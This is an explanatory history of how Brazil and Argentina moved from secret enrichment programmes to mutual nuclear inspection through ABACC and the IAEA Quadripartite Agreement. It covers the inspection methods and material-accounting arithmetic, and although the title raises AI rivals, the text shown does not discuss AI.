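# How Brazil and Argentina Came to Inspect Each Other's Nuclear Sites, and Whether AI Rivals Could Do the Same

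## How and why two secret nuclear programmes were opened and ended

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina renounced nuclear explosives and founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes it as the only two-country nuclear safeguards agency in the world. The two countries had long competed for leadership in South America. Under military governments in the 1970s, both had secretly started nuclear plants out of reach of international inspectors. Foreign governments feared that one or both would build a bomb, but neither did. The two countries took about seventeen years to get from an engineer's visit in 1973 to a common nuclear policy in 1990, and historians still disagree about why they cooperated.

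### Enrichment, safeguards and the treaties

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Many power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, and the same kind of plant can produce either. A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel and which a reprocessing plant extracts.

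Safeguards are the declarations, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In the 1970s, a country outside the main treaties accepted safeguards plant by plant, usually because a foreign seller insisted, and they did not cover whatever the country built for itself.

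Two treaties required more. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all members but five recognised nuclear powers forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Brazil and Argentina stayed out of the NPT because they thought it locked in the advantage of the countries that already had the bomb. Neither fully joined Tlatelolco until the 1990s. Argentina signed without ratifying, and Brazil ratified but would follow the treaty only once every other country had joined (Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues, 2015, *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts*).

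Both delegations at the Tlatelolco talks had also insisted on a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", meaning blasts for civil jobs such as digging canals. But nobody can tell a device built for such work from a bomb. India demonstrated this in May 1974, when it set off what it called a peaceful device using plutonium from a Canadian-designed reactor. Brazil and Argentina conceded in their 1991 treaty, the Guadalajara Agreement, that the two kinds of device cannot be told apart.

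### What each country was building

Argentina's programme was ahead of Brazil's. Its atomic energy commission, CNEA, was founded in 1950 and had only four directors during a period when the country had sixteen presidents. CNEA's engineers thought the country could not enrich uranium, so they chose reactors that run on natural uranium. By 1974 the first of these, Atucha I, was operating near Buenos Aires under IAEA safeguards.

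Their view of enrichment changed in 1978. In March President Jimmy Carter signed the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which cut off American nuclear exports to any country that would not accept safeguards on all its plants. His administration also held back enriched fuel for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. In June CNEA's leaders proposed a remote laboratory to enrich uranium at home, according to *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (Dunlap, 2021). They put it at Pilcaniyeu, a hamlet in Patagonia. The engineers there used gaseous diffusion. They pumped uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, through membranes that the slightly lighter uranium-235 molecules cross a little more easily, and repeated the step many times. In February 1981 a chain of twenty such steps enriched a one-gram sample. The military government kept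 the plant secret until November 1983, three weeks before it left office.

Brazil at first tried to buy nuclear technology abroad, while Argentina was learning to build its own. It had ordered an American reactor that needed enriched fuel, but after the Indian test the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew its guarantee to supply the fuel. In 1975 Brazil turned to West Germany and signed the so-called deal of the century, which covered eight power plants over fifteen years and the technology for the whole uranium cycle. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history drawn from Brazilian, Argentine and German archives, traces what happened to the deal. A 1976 safeguards agreement gave the IAEA access to every facility in the joint programme. The enrichment method included in the deal, the jet nozzle, was experimental and never became competitive. Money also ran short, and by the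 end of the decade Brazilian officers and scientists had lost faith in the Germans' promises.

In 1979 President João Figueiredo, the last of Brazil's military rulers, approved a second, "parallel" programme outside all safeguards. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, staff and budget. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, attributes this to rivalry over scarce money rather than a grand plan. The navy, which wanted nuclear technology chiefly to power submarines, got furthest. It built centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, and by 1985 its engineers were testing a chain of nine at Iperó, in São Paulo state. Meanwhile, the air force drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, a remote base in the Amazon.

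Neither enrichment plant was large. Dunlap writes that Brazil had succeeded on an industrial scale by March 1982, which is hard to reconcile with nine centrifuges on test three years later. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires studied Pilcaniyeu's electricity supply and concluded that it was too small to run the compressors for significant production. That detail comes from *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, the Wilson Center's record of a 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro where former officials of both countries reviewed declassified files with historians.

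### Whether either country sought a bomb

Hibbs (2014), in *Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes*, observes that Brazilians disagree about whether their country had a weapons programme. Most of the evidence that it did comes from Cachimbo. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled two shafts there for nuclear explosions. One was four feet across and 1,050 feet deep, according to the *New York Times* account that Hibbs reproduces on Arms Control Wonk (2014). The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste, and until 1990 it denied having a test site. Lesser evidence includes Brazil's purchase of small quantities of highly enriched uranium from China and a former military minister's statement to *Folha* in 1985 that the country would have its first bomb in 1990.

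There is less evidence for Argentina. After the country lost the Falklands (Malvinas) war of 1982, some officers discussed nuclear weapons as a way of securing the islands, but the armed forces were about to lose power.

Outsiders were alarmed. An American intelligence estimate of September 1982, quoted in Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), warned that a nuclear device in one country could push the other to seek weapons as fast as possible. Even after the two countries had opened their plants, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Brazil's Secret Nuclear Program* (1994) held that both might already be able to make enough material for a Hiroshima-sized bomb.

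Historians who have studied the newer files mostly doubt that the programmes were meant to build a bomb. Spektor finds that some Brazilian officers did want a weapons programme one day but never gained political support, and that the navy, which won the contest for money and authority, argued against weapons. The surviving papers on the parallel programme point to low-level enrichment. Dunlap argues that in both countries even hard-line officers put civil industry ahead of military uses. Wrobel, in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, finds no clear project to build a bomb.

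This reflects a wider disagreement about the rivalry itself. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, among others, see a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other and both arm out of fear. On this reading, each country wanted nuclear technology as insurance against its neighbour. Others, including the editors of the Wilson Center volume, hold that the two countries never feared each other that much.

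The editors warn, however, that retired diplomats tend to remember the cooperation as smoother than it was. At a 1996 workshop, nobody disputed that the Cachimbo news had seriously worried officials and scientists on both sides, but in 2012 the Argentine participants recalled only some bewilderment. Papers on Brazil's programme are also scarce. On this evidence, part of the Brazilian armed forces probably prepared a place to test a device that the country was nowhere near being able to build, and no government in either country is known to have ordered a bomb.

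### From the first visits to the 1990 declaration

At the start, each side knew little about the other. In July 1967, Argentina's Naval Intelligence Service estimated Brazil's nuclear intentions mainly from newspaper articles and the public remarks of scientists, diplomats and officers (*Brazil*, 1967).

Visits gave both sides firmer information. In 1973 Julius Wilberg, a Brazilian engineer, toured Atucha. In June 1974 the plant's director, Jorge Cosentino, received a party from Brazil's war college, explained that safeguards covered the plutonium in the plant's fuel, and invited Brazilian technicians to come and learn any details they wanted. Cosentino argued that cooperation would also answer foreign accusations that the two countries wanted the bomb. Brazil's foreign minister set out the same benefits in a memorandum, but President Ernesto Geisel wrote on it that nuclear cooperation would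 have to wait until the two countries had resolved their "pending issues", including Itaipu.

Brazil and Paraguay planned a giant dam, Itaipu, on the Paraná river, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina feared that Itaipu would deprive its own planned dam at Corpus of the water it needed. The dispute damaged relations for more than a decade, until the three countries agreed in October 1979 on river levels that would allow both projects.

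Seven months later, in May 1980, Figueiredo went to Buenos Aires, the first Brazilian head of state to do so in over forty years. He and General Jorge Videla signed an agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy that provided for exchanges of experts and joint research. Despite its title, the agreement had no non-proliferation clause, as Dunlap points out, and both governments were secretly working on enrichment when they signed it.

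The 1982 Falklands War did more to change military thinking. Brazil was officially neutral when Argentina occupied the islands and Britain sent a fleet to retake them, but it looked after Argentine consular business in London, gave the Argentine navy logistical help and made refuelling harder for British warships. Afterwards, according to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, both countries rewrote their military doctrines around threats from outside the continent. By 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war.

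Argentina's announcement of Pilcaniyeu in November 1983 could still have undone this. The outgoing government wrote to Figueiredo before telling anyone else. Brazilian officials were surprised but took the early warning as a courtesy, and they did not treat the plant as a military threat, though they did speed up their own enrichment work. Five months later a Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, informally proposed that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina accepted, but the Brazilian foreign ministry found no support for the idea elsewhere in its own government and had to withdraw it.

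By 1985 both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil. They first met at Iguaçu that November, about a month after Brazilian military aircraft had twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín offered on the spot to visit the Itaipu dam with Sarney, publicly signalling that the old quarrel was over. The presidents declared that their nuclear programmes were exclusively peaceful and set up a joint working group, but Sarney would not accept the mutual inspections Argentina had been proposing.

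The group had been working for less than a year when *Folha* broke the Cachimbo story. Alfonsín's government accepted the explanation about nuclear waste and did not make a public issue of the matter. Spektor calls this "strategic patience", meaning that Argentina would keep pressing for openness but let Brazil move at its own pace.

In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney around Pilcaniyeu. Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín privately that Brazil could enrich uranium too, before Brazil announced it that September. Ricupero later compared the effect to a tied game. With neither side ahead, it became easier to persuade Brazil's nuclear establishment to stop and talk. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the centrifuges at Iperó, and the presidents made the working group permanent. In November Sarney saw Argentina's reprocessing site at Ezeiza.

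The presidents' tours ended the secrecy about the sites, although they could not have shown how much uranium had passed through the machines. They also showed that the presidents could overrule the people who preferred to keep the sites closed. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, had advised Sarney against receiving Alfonsín because he feared, correctly, that one visit would lead to demands for more.

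Fernando Collor, Brazil's first directly elected president in 29 years, took office in 1990. On 18 September he flew photographers and officials to Cachimbo and threw a symbolic shovelful of cement down the shaft as the heads of the three armed services watched. In November he and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, signed a Declaration on a Common Nuclear Policy at Foz do Iguaçu. In it they approved a Common System under which both countries would account for their nuclear material and have it checked. For this reason, ABACC regards the declaration as the definite step towards its own creation.

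In 1990, Collor stopped the armed forces' secret programme and filled in the shaft. He kept the nuclear submarine project, under civilian oversight and safeguards, and both countries kept the ability to enrich uranium.

### Rival explanations and the dates

No single explanation fits this whole sequence. Those that do best on its beginning tend to do worst on its end.

Freire Junior and colleagues give most weight to the return of democracy. The physics societies of both countries called jointly for mutual control of nuclear work in December 1983, the month Alfonsín took office, and civilian presidents took every step from Iguaçu onwards. But generals had settled the dam dispute and made the 1980 agreement, and a military government sent Brazil early word of Pilcaniyeu. Civilian rule also did not end the secret work by itself. Sarney became president without a popular vote and depended on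 the armed forces' consent, and from the leak of August 1986 to the end of his term his government denied that Cachimbo was a test site. The deciding factor seems to have been how far a president controlled the military. Alfonsín could exert that control early because the Argentine armed forces had just lost a war, while in Brazil it came slowly.

Geisel's note on the memorandum is unusually direct evidence for the easing of the military rivalry. Brazil made nuclear cooperation wait for the dam settlement, and an agreement followed within months. Brazil's help in 1982 also fits, but the secret plants do not. Argentina began Pilcaniyeu in 1978, Brazil approved its parallel programme in the year of the settlement, and both kept building while relations improved. If fear of the neighbour had been the main motive, the work should have slowed.

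Dunlap argues that cooperation grew from below, with engineers such as Cosentino making the first approaches, diplomats following, and the presidents coming last. The order of events partly supports this. In early 1980 the head of CNEA, Carlos Castro Madero, brought the Brazilians a list of possible joint projects, and the agreement followed in May. But for six years the contacts produced no binding commitments. Brazilian officials flatly rejected an Argentine proposal for a joint nuclear declaration in 1976, and Dunlap accepts that nothing formal was possible before the dam settlement. Friendship among engineers did not bring the secret plants into the open either, and some of the institutions involved in the contacts were building them.

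Kutchesfahani (2012), in *Nuclear Engineering International*, makes a related case for the later years, arguing that Menem and Collor adopted a system of mutual inspection designed by the working group of 1985. The group brought scientists and officials together every 120 days, alternately in each country, to exchange technical information and design the system. This explains well how the presidents could approve a worked-out accounting system in 1990 rather than just another promise. It explains the timing less well, because their predecessors had created the group, and no one acted on its designs until Menem and Collor were in office.

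Foreign pressure helped both to start the secret programmes and to end them. Pilcaniyeu began three months after Carter signed the 1978 act, and Roberto Ornstein, who ran CNEA's international affairs from 1979, has said that the act led to the plant. He had an interest in blaming Washington, but the dates fit his account. American policy thus helped to produce the secret plants, and it also gave the two governments a common grievance, which drew them together by 1980. US trade embargoes later in the 1980s led Brazilian companies to favour international inspection, according to Freire Junior and colleagues. John Redick argued in a 1995 paper for the Stimson Center that export controls made the programmes slower and more expensive but fed the nationalism behind them, whereas the prospect of investment and advanced technology gave people inside each country a reason to demand change. The dates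 are consistent with his argument, since export controls coincided with the start of secret work in 1978, and the prospect of investment and technology coincided with its end in 1990.

Cost and technical problems affected both programmes throughout. *The Military Program in Brazil* (Barletta, 1997) attributes the failure of the German deal to financial difficulties in the late 1970s. In August 1979 an Argentine diplomat noted that this failure had left Brazilian technicians idle and Brazil open to working with Argentina. During the 1980s debt and inflation shrank both nuclear budgets. Lack of money explains why the plants stayed small and why finance ministries wanted them smaller. It does not explain why the two governments opened them to each other, since a government can wind down a secret programme without showing it to anyone. Heavy debt also did not stop Brazil from advancing its centrifuge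 work after 1983.

The wish for economic integration is the explanation that best fits the end of the programmes. The nuclear declaration of 1985 was part of a broad plan to integrate the two economies. Menem and Collor both won office on promises to tame inflation, and both wanted foreign capital, which suspicion about their nuclear plants might keep away. The political scientist Etel Solingen based an influential account of the case on such economic motives. The two countries founded the trade bloc Mercosur in 1991, the same year as ABACC. Economic integration does not explain the nuclear cooperation agreement of 1980, when trade between the two countries was modest and the generals on both sides were still protecting their industries.

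## Setting up and running the mutual inspections

### Choosing a joint agency

Between 1974 and 1990, people inside and outside the two governments proposed several ways for Brazil and Argentina to check on each other. The least demanding was an exchange of visits. In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, went to Buenos Aires and Brasília to propose that both countries renounce nuclear explosives and let each other monitor their plants on site. Neither would have to join the NPT or the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and existing IAEA safeguards would stay in place. According to *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, partly because it might calm Canada, an important nuclear partner that had hardened its terms after India's nuclear test. Brazilian officials dismissed it as a private citizen's initiative, and the Carter administration was sceptical too.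 Visits alone, like the presidents' later tours, could not have shown whether any uranium was missing.

In July 1974, in the run-up to West Germany's reactor deal with Brazil, the West German ambassador Werner Ungerer had proposed a much more ambitious scheme, a South American version of Euratom, the European body that inspects nuclear plants in its member countries. Brazil and Argentina would be the first members of SUDATOM, as the Germans called it, and their neighbours might join later. West Germany had a commercial interest in the scheme, since a regional inspectorate would make it easier to sell sensitive technology to a country that refused to sign the NPT, and local inspectors would cost less. Ungerer also imagined shared enrichment and reprocessing plants in several parts of the world, each serving the reactors around it. The Brazilians were not convinced, and the two sides dropped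 the subject.

Argentina revived the name SUDATOM in 1986 for a proposed agency that other Latin American countries could join. It hoped that inspections would discourage any bomb project in the region and let both countries drop their reservations about Tlatelolco. The proposal didn't specify whether inspections would be regular or occasional. Neither version of SUDATOM settled what would happen to the national nuclear commissions, CNEA in Argentina and CNEN in Brazil, which would have had to give up some authority or merge into the new body.

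Experts from both countries spent about a year drafting the Common System. They had in mind a simpler arrangement, in which CNEN would inspect Argentina's plants and CNEA would inspect Brazil's. Marco Marzo, a safeguards specialist who later became ABACC's secretary, said in a 2015 interview that Collor and Menem surprised the drafters at their 1990 meeting in Foz do Iguaçu by announcing that they wanted a separate organisation to run the system. According to Marzo, the negotiators had recognised that if one country's commission found an anomaly in the other country's plant, the finding could itself start a dispute.

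If CNEN's inspectors had reported uranium missing from an Argentine plant, the report would have been an accusation by the Brazilian state, and Argentina would have had reason to question Brazil's motive. Brazil might also have kept quiet about a small discrepancy to avoid a quarrel. A joint agency eases both problems because Argentine officials help evaluate the finding before anyone acts on it. Marzo was recalling events some 25 years old and had gone on to help run the agency, so the account is not neutral. But it fits the outcome, since the two governments went further than inspection by national commissions and stopped short of a regional body like Euratom.

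They also wanted a buffer between themselves and the rest of the world. Bernadino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer and safeguards expert, compared the new agency to cotton between two crystals, which are hard but break if they knock together. Brazil had developed its own centrifuges and distrusted international institutions. Its officials worried about industrial espionage, because an inspector who gets close enough to a centrifuge to check it may also learn how to build one. ABACC, as the "verification cotton", let outsiders have Brazil's programme checked while Brazil kept some control over who saw what.

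### What the Guadalajara Agreement bans and creates

The two countries signed the agreement on 18 July 1991 in Guadalajara, Mexico. Both congresses approved it, and it took effect on 12 December that year.

Each country promises to use all nuclear material and facilities under its control only for peaceful purposes. According to the summary by NTI, an American non-profit that tracks nuclear treaties, neither country may test, make or acquire a nuclear weapon, or help or authorise anyone else to do so, even indirectly. Each must also prevent such acts on its own territory. A further clause forbids receiving, storing, installing or deploying a nuclear weapon, so neither country could host an ally's weapons.

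Article 1 extends the ban to every nuclear explosive, including "peaceful" ones, because "at present no technical distinction can be made" between those and weapons. "At present" ties this part of the ban to the state of technology, so both governments could give up peaceful explosions without admitting they had been wrong to want them.

The agreement relies on the Common System rather than a ban on enrichment. The Common System covers all nuclear material in all nuclear activities in both countries, including military laboratories. ABACC was created to run this system.

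Each country appoints two of the four members of the commission that governs the agency. In 2022 each sent one person from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authority. The commission supervises the staff, keeps the list of qualified inspectors and reports to both governments every year. A secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, with six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, does the daily work. The secretary and deputy secretary come from different countries and swap posts every year. According to Dunlap, an Argentine and a Brazilian also share each of the four technical areas: inspections, accounting, equipment and planning. Neither country can therefore plan an inspection or judge its results without the other's officials taking part.

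The two governments pay equal shares of ABACC's budget, which Dunlap put at about $5 million a year in 2022. According to ABACC, they must also guarantee its independence, though they choose its commissioners and nominate its inspectors. In a separate agreement, published by Brazil's Câmara dos Deputados (1994), the Brazilian government recognised ABACC, its commission and its secretariat as legal persons.

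If ABACC finds a breach, it can make sure that the neighbour knows, but it has little other power of its own. Two of its directors told Dunlap in 2014 that the agency was not a nuclear police force. When records and measurements disagree seriously, ABACC can call a special inspection, which may include places and information outside the normal routine. It sends its assessment to the national authority of the country concerned, and the commission informs both governments. If a country had broken its commitments, NTI writes, the IAEA would refer the case to the United Nations Security Council.

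### From declaration to assessment

An inspection starts with a written description of the plant's layout and equipment, which inspectors visit to confirm. The country then sends ABACC three kinds of report: a list of everything that entered or left the plant, typically every month; a list of everything physically present on a given date, typically once a year; and a balance that reconciles the two. ABACC processed 579 such reports in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

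The secretariat next picks a team from the other country. Inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC borrows them for a particular mission rather than keeping them on its permanent staff. In 2024, ABACC called on 27 of the 53 Brazilians on its list and 28 of the 47 Argentines. New inspectors first take a safeguards course, and ABACC trained ten more Argentines in Buenos Aires in October 2026.

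Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the two directors Dunlap interviewed, considered this borrowing a strength. An IAEA inspector may arrive at a plant without knowing its technology in detail, but ABACC's inspectors work with similar equipment at home and are more likely to notice when something looks wrong. That knowledge also makes them better able to learn a neighbour's trade secrets, so the espionage problem remains, but the inspectors come from a country whose own secrets are equally exposed.

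At the plant, the inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports sent to ABACC. They count the containers, check their labels and weigh some of them. They can also use portable detectors to measure the radiation from a container and estimate the enrichment of the uranium inside without opening it. They took 1,581 such measurements in 2024.

Inspectors take away a small amount of material when they need a more exact answer. This is awkward at enrichment plants, where the uranium is in a gas, uranium hexafluoride. ABACC developed a method that captures the gas on pellets of alumina, a solid, and its inspectors first used it in a routine inspection in 2024. That year they took 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 environmental samples, which they use to look for stray particles of uranium. These particles can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than it declared.

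Inspectors cannot stay at every site, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A broken seal means someone may have opened a container, and the pictures show what moved while the inspectors were away. If both are in order, the next team does not have to measure everything again. ABACC used 1,265 seals in 2024 and owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. At four nuclear power plants, the equipment also sends signals to Rio that show whether it is still working.

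ABACC cannot afford its own laboratories, so it uses existing ones in the two countries. Dunlap notes that a sample from Brazil may go to an Argentine laboratory, or vice versa. Each country therefore helps analyse the other's samples as well as inspect its sites. The IAEA and the US Department of Energy test the laboratories by organising exercises in which the laboratories compare their results with those of others.

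The inspectors then go back to headquarters and write their report. The secretariat compares it with the country's declarations, decides whether these were complete and correct, and sends its assessment to the national authority.

### The inspection record

ABACC carried out its first inspections in 1992 and its thousandth in 2000. By the spring of 2025 the total had passed 3,600, including more than 350 unannounced inspections, according to ABACC's *General Statement of the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control* (2025). In 2025 the agency made 119 inspections at 75 sites, with a pool of 98 inspectors. The annual report for 2024 gives more detail:

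| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites under safeguards | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Checks of a site's full stock | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| All inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Visits to verify plant design | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 | 543 |

Inspectors spent more than twice as many days in Brazil as in Argentina, although Argentina has twice as many sites. One reason was specific to that year, when the Angra 2 power plant moved spent fuel into dry storage from April to September. Because the fuel is harder for inspectors to reach once it is in storage, ABACC kept people at the plant almost continuously to watch the transfer. The rest of the difference is partly due to the types of site, since half of Argentina's are laboratories, stores and other small installations,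 while Brazil has three of the five enrichment plants.

The agency's public statements suggest a somewhat larger presence than the table shows. In 2025 ABACC told an NPT meeting that it had three or four inspectors on missions on an average day, but the 543 inspector-days of 2024 average out to about one and a half inspectors a day. The higher figure roughly matches the annual report's separate count of about 1,200 days on which inspectors were available.

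ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken the agreement, and it has never publicly reported a diversion. This record is consistent with both countries keeping their word, but it also means that nobody has yet seen the agency handle a serious anomaly. The negotiators preferred a joint agency so that such an anomaly could be resolved without a quarrel between the two governments.

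### How the accounts can reveal a theft

Safeguards aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of nuclear material soon enough for others to react, and to deter anyone from diverting it. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, calls timely detection their primary technical objective. At the end of 2024, Brazil and Argentina together held 4,655 significant quantities. One significant quantity is about 0.02 per cent of that total, far too little for its loss to show up in accounts that cover a whole country. The Common System therefore divides the nuclear sites into zones, called material balance areas, and keeps a separate account for each.

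The sum is the same as for any warehouse:

opening stock + receipts − shipments = stock that should be there

A hypothetical plant handles uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. It starts the year with 5,000 kg of uranium, receives 20,000 kg and ships 18,000 kg, so the books show 7,000 kg. Inspectors measure 6,985 kg. Accountants call the missing 15 kg "material unaccounted for".

Only 3.5 per cent of that uranium is uranium-235, so the gap contains 0.525 kg of it. For uranium at this level of enrichment, the IAEA sets the significant quantity at 75 kg of uranium-235. The gap is therefore 0.7 per cent of a significant quantity.

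A gap this small need not mean theft. Scales are never exact, and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. The invented plant handled 25,000 kg in the year, counting its opening stock. If its measurements together could be wrong by 0.1 per cent, the records could be off by 25 kg with nothing missing. Inspectors would still look for the cause, especially if the plant reported a shortfall every year, since accidental errors should produce surpluses as well as shortfalls. But removing a full significant quantity would mean taking about 2,143 kg, close to a third of the stock.

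Inspectors have to check the enrichment level of the uranium in the containers as well as its weight, because the amount of uranium-235 depends on both. If the missing 15 kg were enriched to 90 per cent, it would contain 13.5 kg of uranium-235, more than half of the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as significant for highly enriched uranium.

The inspectors do not have to check every container. Suppose the plant keeps its 7,000 kg in 100 containers of 70 kg each, and someone has falsified ten of them, for example by replacing the uranium with something of equal weight. The inspectors pick 20 at random and test them well enough to recognise a false one. The chance that the first falsified container is outside their sample is 80 in 100. If it is, the chance for the next is 79 in 99, then 78 in 98, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives the chance that the inspectors miss all ten, which is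 a little under 10 per cent. They will therefore find at least one false container about 90 per cent of the time.

If only one container is false, inspectors who test a random sample of 20 have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. They would have to test 90 to raise that chance to 90 per cent. This matters little at this plant, because one container holds only about 3 per cent of a significant quantity. A thief would have to empty 31 containers to get a whole significant quantity, and a random sample of 20 would then include at least one of them more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

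The thief could instead take some material from every container. To reach a significant quantity, the thief would have to remove nearly a third of each container's contents, which even a rough measurement would reveal. Smaller thefts spread over many containers are harder to detect and require more exact tests, so inspectors combine many quick measurements with a few laboratory samples.

These odds depend on surprise. An operator who knew which containers the inspectors would choose could take material from the others, and one who knew the date could borrow material from another plant to fill the gap. Inspectors guard against the first by choosing containers at random, and they make borrowing harder by visiting unannounced and checking several plants at once. But they can sample only the containers on the plant's list, so even a perfect sample cannot reveal uranium that a country never declared.

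## Bringing in international inspectors, and what stays unchecked

Mutual inspection let Brazil and Argentina check on each other, but it gave other governments less assurance. ABACC's inspectors, commissioners and money all came from the two countries under inspection, and both had once hidden enrichment plants. If they had agreed to keep open a path to the bomb, or just to overlook an awkward discrepancy, no outsider would have been in a position to notice. There is no sign that they did, but foreign suppliers wanted more than the two countries' word. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, made IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material a condition for major nuclear exports, and ABACC could not meet that condition alone.

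On 13 December 1991, the day after the Guadalajara Agreement took effect, Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna. It came into force on 4 March 1994.

### How the two agencies share the work

The agreement gives the IAEA the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in the two countries. It builds on the Common System, as the text in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) shows. Plant operators keep records, the countries report to ABACC, and ABACC keeps the central accounts. ABACC reports changes in the stocks to the IAEA every month. It also sends full balances at agreed intervals and a copy of each of its inspection reports.

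The IAEA is not allowed to simply accept these findings. It makes its own measurements and can bring its own instruments. The two agencies plan inspections jointly and take samples together from the same randomly chosen containers. Sampling together spares the operator a second interruption and rules out the choice of container as the reason for any difference in their results. Each agency still has to reach its own conclusion.

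The IAEA had reason to be cautious about a new and untested partner, so the agreement ties the number of IAEA inspections partly to how promptly ABACC reports, how independent its safeguards are of the plant operators, and how well its figures match the IAEA's own measurements. The IAEA's share of the inspections can fall if ABACC performs well and rise if it doesn't.

A formula sets the upper limit. It uses a unit called the effective kilogram, which for uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Squaring makes highly enriched uranium count for far more than reactor fuel. The hypothetical plant described earlier receives 20,000 kg of uranium a year at 3.5 per cent:

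20,000 × 0.035² = 24.5 effective kilograms

For a plant of this kind, the IAEA may use up to 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 days per effective kilogram, which comes to about 110 days. The limit is 50 days for a reactor and at least 450 for a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. Within these limits, the IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum necessary. It usually gives a week's notice, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants, and it can make some visits unannounced.

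### When they disagree

A liaison committee of all four parties handles practical problems and meets at least once a year. If the IAEA thinks ABACC is not delivering the reports or inspections it promised, the committee must meet as soon as possible and can propose a new division of inspections. A dispute about the meaning of the agreement can go to five arbitrators, whose decisions bind all four parties. Brazil, Argentina and ABACC together choose two arbitrators, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect a chair.

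The arbitrators have no say, however, over a finding that the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, which is the most serious finding a country can face. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, makes that finding and can then report the country to the UN Security Council without proving a diversion. The Board must give the country a reasonable chance to reassure it and must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide. A clean assessment from ABACC could help the country at that point but could not settle the matter. The Board can also demand urgent action from ABACC or either government during arbitration.

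This power is much stronger than any ABACC has, and for declared material it answers the worry about collusion. To hide a theft, the two countries would have to deceive inspectors from outside the region as well as each other's.

### Joining Tlatelolco and the NPT

The Treaty of Tlatelolco came into force for Brazil and Argentina in 1994, after they and Chile had proposed amendments to it. The original text allowed one member to request a special inspection of another, which Brazil and Argentina thought likely to cause conflict. The amended treaty left such inspections to the IAEA alone.

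Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both had called the treaty discriminatory because other members had to forgo nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised in return only to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. Nationalists in many developing countries called this a new colonialism.

The NPT still had the same two classes of member in 1998, but Brazil and Argentina now had less reason to stay out. They had already renounced nuclear explosives and opened all their declared material to the IAEA, so joining required little more of them, while staying out made foreign suppliers suspicious. They did not need a new inspection system either. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* (1991) lists exchanges of letters, published between 1997 and 2000, that linked the existing agreement to both treaties. Brazil's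 Congress did not entirely drop the old complaint, and approved the NPT on the understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective steps to disarm.

### Sites that nobody declares

ABACC and the IAEA mainly check what the two countries have declared. On a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors may see the records but may visit only agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection somewhere else, but if the country or ABACC objects, the dispute goes to the Board or the arbitrators. This power has been hard to use in other countries. When the Board called for a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the NPT.

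Three other countries show what ordinary safeguards can miss. In the 1980s Iraq, an NPT member, secretly worked on enrichment, partly at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre where IAEA inspectors regularly checked declared fuel. The scale of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and disclosed this in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

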